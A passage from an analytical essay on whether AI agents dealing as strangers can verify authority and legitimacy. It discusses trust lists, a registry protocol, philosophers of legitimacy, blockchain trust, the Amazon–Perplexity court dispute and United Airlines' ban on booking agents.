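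Published trust lists help verifiers choose which issuers to trust. In the European Union, each member state publishes a signed list of the providers it supervises for services such as electronic signatures, and the European Commission publishes a list of these lists. A supplier's agent could download them in advance, then check a credential and identify the government that supervises its issuer without contacting anyone.

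Governments and software makers can disagree about who belongs on a list of trusted issuers. When the EU decided to require browsers to recognise certain certificates from supervised providers, hundreds of researchers warned that governments could use those certificates to intercept web traffic. A supplier that can remove an issuer from its own list is better protected against this than one that must accept the official list. But if many suppliers remove different issuers, fewer strangers will be able to deal with each other.

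Public logs and trust lists show which credentials an issuer has signed and who supervises it, but not whether the issuer rejected a company that met its published requirements.

### Recomputing a gatekeeper's decisions

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes a way for outsiders to check admission decisions. A marketplace or consortium would still decide which agents to admit, but it would publish its rules, and anyone could recompute from recorded data whether it had followed them.

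Kroehl calls the method the Combined Evidence Protocol. The registry stores data about the organisations that rely on the rules and records a hash of the data on blockchains. A verifier downloads the data, compares the hash and runs a fixed calculation. On the production network, the result would be positive only if five conditions held together:

1. At least 31 days have passed since the registry recorded the hash, and no qualified participant has objected.
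2. At least 101 organisations have passed a test for false identities.
3. They form at least four independent clusters.
4. No organisation has more than 10% of the voting weight.
5. No cluster has more than 33%.

The combination is harder to manipulate than a simple headcount, but two clusters acting together could still hold 66% of the weight. Two organisations are placed in the same cluster if the endorsers they share make up a large enough proportion of all the endorsers of either. With a threshold of 80%, two organisations with ten endorsers each belong together if they share nine (9/11, or 82%), but not if they share eight (8/12, or 67%). An attacker could therefore vary the endorsements to make related organisations look independent, although they would also have to pass the test for false identities. Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tested the thresholds under attack.

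More importantly, the calculation falls short of its aim because all five conditions concern the organisations that rely on the rules, not any particular applicant. A marketplace could have 101 independent participants and still have broken its own rules when it rejected the manufacturer. To recompute that decision, an outsider would need the rules, the application and the evidence the marketplace considered. Kroehl's system also produces signed verdicts on whether an agent's mandate permits a proposed action, and these are closer to what the manufacturer would need.

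Kroehl argues that recomputation removes the oracle problem because nobody has to trust a single party to measure the conditions. Recomputation does remove the need to trust somebody's arithmetic, but the inputs include trust scores and the results of the registry's own filters, and repeating a calculation on incomplete data gives the same wrong answer. As with other logs, the manufacturer would need a signed receipt to show that the marketplace had left out the manufacturer's application.

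Much of the system is also still a plan:

| Part | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registry, signed credentials and signed verdicts | Running since March 2026, with dozens of agents |
| Blocking a company's own agent after a negative verdict | Available, but the company has to connect the service to its own systems |
| Calculation of the five conditions | Can run on a test network, with lower thresholds |
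| Register of participating organisations and use of several blockchains | Not yet built |
| Checks by anyone, without access to confidential data | Designed; in the first phase, verifiers need a contract |

Kroehl openly says that his company, MolTrust, runs the registry, and he lists an independent security audit among the remaining tasks. Until other organisations hold the data and can recompute the results, participants have to trust MolTrust much as they would trust any other registry.

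Recomputation would also confirm decisions that follow a bad rule. If a marketplace's published policy admitted only its owner's business partners, anyone could verify that it had correctly rejected the manufacturer.

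## Whether legitimacy can be a property of an interaction

A marketplace may follow its own rules in rejecting the manufacturer, and the manufacturer may still call the decision illegitimate. In their ACM post, Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf predict that legitimacy will become "a verifiable property of interaction rather than an external assumption". Whether they are right depends on what legitimacy is and what software can check.

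### The argument for the claim

The three authors do not present their reasoning as a formal argument, but a reader can reconstruct it as follows:

1. Between strangers, an action is legitimate if it follows the procedures that both sides have agreed to or that otherwise apply to them.
2. Software can check whether an action has followed these procedures.
3. Therefore, an action that passes all the checks is legitimate.

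The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them.

The first premise has respectable support. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described situations in which only the procedure determines the right result. If people freely make a series of fair bets, any final distribution of the money is fair. The price of a component seems similar. If nobody lied or used force, there is little other basis for judging whether €30 was the right price. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1969) described legitimacy as a general readiness to accept decisions before knowing what they will be, and thought that procedures create this readiness. Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that their opinion of the police and courts depended more on fair treatment than on getting the result they wanted. Strangers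 have a particular reason to rely on procedure because they share no history and perhaps few values.

Rawls contrasted betting with a criminal trial, which has an independent standard, namely whether the defendant committed the crime. A court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. The purchase is more like the trial, because the two agents completed every procedure they had, but the order failed a separate standard set by the law of the destination market. A defender of the argument can answer that the agents left out a procedure, since they could have checked the regulator's register. This answer works whenever someone has already put the standard in a form that software can look up.

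For the second premise, Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf draw an analogy with internet routing. An application sending data across the internet need not trust every network along the way, because it can rely on the protocol and on checks at both ends. They expect a trust layer to play a similar role for agents' conduct.

The analogy with message delivery doesn't establish that legitimacy can be a property of an interaction. A receiver can check that a message arrived intact without relying on an institution, but can't tell from the message whether it should have gone to somebody else. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside the country by announcing itself as the route to some of YouTube's addresses. Networks around the world followed the protocol and accepted the announcement, and for about two hours much of YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan. Network operators have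 since introduced signed statements of which network may announce which addresses. They check these statements against certificates from the five regional registries that allocate addresses, because the right to an address depends on an institution.

### Authority comes from institutions

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot analysed rights of this kind in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). Within an institution, certain people can create a new state of affairs by performing a particular act. Jones and Sergot write this as

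*A* ⇒ₛ *B*,

which means that *A* counts as *B* in institution *s*. If *A* is "the finance director signs the order" and *s* is the manufacturer, then *B* could be "the manufacturer has placed the order". If a visitor signs the same form with the same pen, the manufacturer has ordered nothing.

Having this power differs from having permission to use it. In an example that Jones and Sergot take from the logician David Makinson, church authorities forbid a priest to marry a couple who haven't promised to raise their children in the faith. If he performs the ceremony anyway, he has broken the rule, but the couple are married. Similarly, the manufacturer may have told its agent never to order after 6 p.m., but an order placed at 7 p.m. may still bind the company.

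On this view, a check can only detect a status that an institution has created. In November 2016, the Indian government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The next morning their watermarks were still genuine, so a machine that examined only the paper would have accepted them.

A supporter of the claim can reply that a check only has to reveal a status, not create it. A recent statement from the right registry can show the supplier whether the finance director's signature commits the manufacturer, just as a current list of valid notes would have corrected the machine. Sometimes an institution even decides that a record creates the status. In England, looking up the owner of a house is almost the same as establishing who owns it, because an entry in the land register can make somebody the legal owner even if the transfer was forged, until somebody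 gets the register corrected.

This reply is good enough for the supplier in practice, but it changes the claim. The English register has its effect because Parliament gave it that effect. The supplier can verify that the order is authorised in institution *s*, but not that it is authorised independently of any institution. Authorisation is a relation between the order and an institution, and the order carries evidence of that relation.

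### Acceptance and justification

The institution may itself lack legitimacy. The sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, explained the legitimacy of a system of rule by people's belief in it. They may believe in it because it is traditional, because they are devoted to a leader, or because the proper body enacted its rules in the proper way. The last reason fits machine-checkable rules best, but legitimacy still depends on what people believe about the rules.

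In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham objected that belief is not enough, since a government can produce it with propaganda. He set three conditions for legitimate power, which apply to the regulator in the purchase roughly as follows:

| Beetham's condition | What it would mean for the regulator | What the supplier's agent could check |
|---|---|---|
| Power follows established rules | The regulator banned the part under powers that the law gives it | Much of this, from signed laws and registers |
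| Beliefs shared by the powerful and those subject to them justify the rules | The ban protects users from a real hazard, and is not there to shelter a domestic producer | That somebody published reasons, but not whether they are good ones |
| Those subject to the power show their consent | People vote, take part in consultations or otherwise express agreement | That somebody voted or signed, but not whether they had a real choice |

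Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, applies a similar idea to blockchains in *The Most Important Scarce Resource Is Legitimacy* (2021). He calls an outcome legitimate when people broadly accept it and do their part to bring it about because each expects the others to do the same. A fair process is only one of the ways he lists to reach this state, along with brute force, continuity, fairness, performance and participation.

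His example is Steem, a blockchain for social media on which coin holders vote for the operators. In early 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind it, which held about 20% of the coins. Users believed that the company had promised not to vote with these coins. Sun gained control of the network with the help of exchanges, which voted with coins they held for their customers. The software counted these votes correctly and every check passed, but much of the community treated the outcome as illegitimate. Many users copied the ledger to a new blockchain called Hive and left out the coins that had taken part in the takeover.

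The best answer is that Weber, Beetham and Buterin write about systems of rule, while the supplier has to judge one order. A driver can receive a legitimate parking ticket without anyone first justifying the constitution. If the rules are legitimate, an action that follows them is legitimate too, so the only thing left to check is whether the action follows them.

I think this answer is right about ordinary orders under settled law, but it gives up the original claim. An order can inherit legitimacy only from rules that are already legitimate, and nothing attached to the order can make them so. Mateescu's condition that users can contest and stop what their agents do also has to hold after the agent acts. Evidence created when the order is placed can show that a cancellation procedure exists, but not that it will work next week.

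### People outside the deal

Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier are both satisfied, but the device that contains the component later injures its user, who was not a party to their agreement. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that rules of conduct are valid only if everyone they might affect could agree to them in a rational discussion. Two agents that exchange proofs have consulted only their principals, not the other people their actions might affect.

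Ordinary trade does not meet such a standard case by case either. A shopper who buys the last loaf does not ask the next customer for permission. Legislators and regulators are supposed to represent people who are not party to a trade, and product approval exists largely because the users of a device cannot inspect its parts. When the supplier's agent checks the approval, it therefore also protects some outsiders. How well this works depends on the law, which may not cover the case or may have been made in a country where the people affected cannot vote.

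Some effects also can't be seen in any single deal. Suppose the world has 50,000 of the components, and hospitals will need 5,000 to repair ventilators. Within ten minutes, 125 manufacturers' agents order 400 each. Every order is authorised and lawful, but none are left for the hospitals. A government could require sellers to keep 5,000 components in reserve, but a supplier would then need a running total for all suppliers to check an order. Like the rule against pricing by nationality, this rule concerns many dealings at once. Even a perfect proof about one order can't rule out such effects.

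### Where the chain of proof ends

Every credential chain ends at a trust anchor, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the same structure in law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he traced a by-law's validity to a statute, and the statute's validity to a "rule of recognition" that officials use to identify the law. That rule is neither valid nor invalid, because there is no higher rule to test it against. Officials simply accept it. Hart compared it to the metal bar in Paris that had served as the standard metre until 1960, which people could use to test other measures but not to show that the bar itself was a metre long.

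Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf never claimed that parties without a common anchor could verify one another, so this point does not refute them. The same point applies to courts, banks and scientific instruments. An anchor that nobody can prove may still deserve acceptance because it has a good record, submits to audits, or answers to an elected government. The supplier can weigh this evidence when it chooses its anchors, long before an order arrives.

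But then the answer to whether an order is legitimate depends on who verifies it. A company in Crimea can have a correctly signed certificate from the Russian company register. A Russian supplier may accept it, while a supplier in the European Union, which does not recognise Russia's annexation of Crimea, has reason to refuse. Both suppliers check the same order and signatures and get the same results, but they disagree about who may register companies in Crimea, so more signatures from the same register would not help.

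### Whether "trustless" technology removes trust

Blockchain developers often call their systems "trustless", which suggests that users no longer need to rely on a party that could betray them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already questioned the idea that better security produces trust in *Securing Trust Online* (2001). She argued that if locks and surveillance leave the other side no opportunity to cheat, a person has certainty and does not need trust. She also observed that security mostly keeps out outsiders, whereas much of the harm online comes from insiders, such as established companies that mislead their customers. Similarly, verifying a supplier's identity does not prevent it from sending bad parts.

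In *Blockchain as a Confidence Machine* (2020), Primavera De Filippi, Morshed Mannan and Wessel Reijers draw a related distinction between confidence and trust. Confidence is the expectation that a system will keep working predictably. Trust means accepting the risk that somebody may let you down. They argue that a blockchain increases confidence in the system, and so reduces the need to trust the other party to a deal. However, this confidence depends on the people who govern the system, including its developers and the operators of its computers, and users have to trust them. Steem's users could predict how the software would count votes, but not what a few exchanges would do with their customers' coins.

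In his 2019 essay on blockchain, Bruce Schneier likewise wrote that it shifts some trust from people and institutions to technology, and he warned that users may have no recourse when the technology fails. His later account of AI includes security technologies among four things that make people behave in a trustworthy way, along with morals, concern for reputation and laws. Laws and security technologies work on a large scale and allow strangers to deal with each other. But he holds that the market will not provide this social trust without government, because companies pursue profit at society's expense. He also wants regulation to bind the people and companies that control AI systems, since he sees a human as responsible for whatever an AI does.

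This dispute is partly about the word "trustless". Engineers often use it to mean that no single participant can cheat, which may be true even though everybody relies on the software. Moving trust can also be worthwhile. A supplier that receives its €12,000 through a bank relies on one company that it can sue. If the payment comes over a large blockchain, the supplier relies on many operators, who would have to act together to cheat it but would be very hard to sue. The blockchain may suit companies in two countries whose courts do not cooperate, though those companies also have the least help if the software has a fault. I therefore lean towards the view of De Filippi and her co-authors that the technology changes whom the supplier depends on, sometimes for the better, but leaves open whether those people deserve the role.

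### When the user says yes and the website says no

The question becomes practical when two parties with some claim to authority disagree about whether an agent may act. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity then declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) called this a covert intrusion. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity replied that its users' login details stayed on their own devices and that Amazon was more interested in showing them advertisements, Insurance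 Journal (2025) reported. Amazon was also developing its own shopping assistants.

The courts gave opposite answers. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. It found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order.

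The appeal depended on how the assistant works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon, with the help of a tool. One of them, Eric Tung, had said at the hearing that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to a report carried by Stockopedia. He had suggested a different one, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in.

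The appeal court decided who had acted, but not whether a customer's permission outranks Amazon's refusal. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then relied more on contracts. It began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and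 appeared to store customers' login details, while Meta said that Muse could not see passwords. On 21 September, Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. In the latest ruling, made by 1 December, a judge removed part of that complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). No court has yet finally decided whose permission counts.

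The five proofs would have helped establish some of the facts in the dispute. A signed identity would have shown Amazon that an agent was visiting, but it would also have enabled Amazon to shut the agent out. Attestation might have shown which software ran on the user's computer, which mattered to the appeal court.

The delegation chain is harder because there are two, one for spending the customer's money and one for access to the account. The money belongs to the customer, who can authorise an agent to spend it, so the first chain is complete. The account exists on Amazon's computers and under Amazon's conditions. If access requires Amazon's permission, the second chain runs from Amazon to the customer to the agent, and it breaks where Amazon forbids customers to let agents in. If customers are instead entitled to use whatever tool they like, as they are with browsers, the agent needs no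 permission from Amazon.

Software can apply either model, but it cannot determine which is right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and three other organisations filed a brief in support of Perplexity. The appeal court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". But a website needs some power to exclude visitors, if only to stop attacks. Eric Goldman, who publishes the blog McCarthy wrote for, sees problems either way. If the law enforces every website's refusal, people may break rules they never knew about, and if it does not, even clearly stated wishes have no legal force. This dispute is about whether Amazon's power is justified, which is Beetham's second condition, and the evidence attached to a purchase cannot help resolve it.

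Airlines also have different rules, so an agent with the same key, user and mandate may be allowed at one and forbidden at another. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines began to require written permission for any agent that searches or books on its website or app. The rule applies even if a person supervises the agent, according to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. It also applies when travellers have willingly shared their passwords. United says it will cancel agents' bookings without notice, except those made before that date. Delta and American have made allowances for AI-assisted transactions, though their policies differ, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. Southwest lets people search its flights in ChatGPT and then pay on its own site.

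A defender of the claim could treat each airline's policy as one more rule to check, but only if software can find and read the policy. United's ban was in its legal text. On 14 November, its robots.txt, the file that specifies where automated visitors may go on a website, did not name any AI agents.

One of United's reasons would also stand whatever proof an agent offered. At check-in, passengers must confirm that their bags contain no prohibited items such as explosives, and United says a person has to do this. In Jones and Sergot's language, the same click counts as a confirmation if the passenger makes it and may count as nothing if an agent does. Under United's terms, anyone who uses an agent on the site accepts those terms, and so does the person for whom the agent acts. The agent has no permission to be there, yet United treats it as having the power to bind its principal, much like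 Makinson's priest.

United has commercial reasons too. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he did not want "to create another middleman". Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf want proofs so that agents can deal with each other without an intermediary, but United sees the traveller's agent itself as an intermediary.

### A weaker conclusion that holds

The argument still holds if its conclusion specifies what it depends on. Let *R* be the anchors that the supplier accepts, *P* the rules that it applies, and *t* the time of its latest evidence. If software can check every rule in *P* and the software's inputs are true, an order that passes is authorised and compliant according to *R* and *P*, as of *t*. The conclusion needs this qualification because authority depends on institutions and the anchor is unproved, but neither problem requires any further change. If permissions conflict, somebody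 with the standing to do so must also have decided whose rule prevails.

The other two objections defeat the stronger conclusion, that an order which passes is legitimate in the full sense. Even with perfect evidence, a check against *P* cannot show that *P* is justified, or that people outside the deal have no fair complaint about it. Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf lose little by accepting this, because they use "legitimacy" in the narrower sense. They also call responsibility "the social outcome of coordinated action" and accountability its technical basis, which leaves room for people to judge the rules. The weaker conclusion will usually be enough for the supplier with 400 components to sell. But it offers little to a manufacturer that every marketplace has excluded by correctly applying a rule the manufacturer considers unfair.
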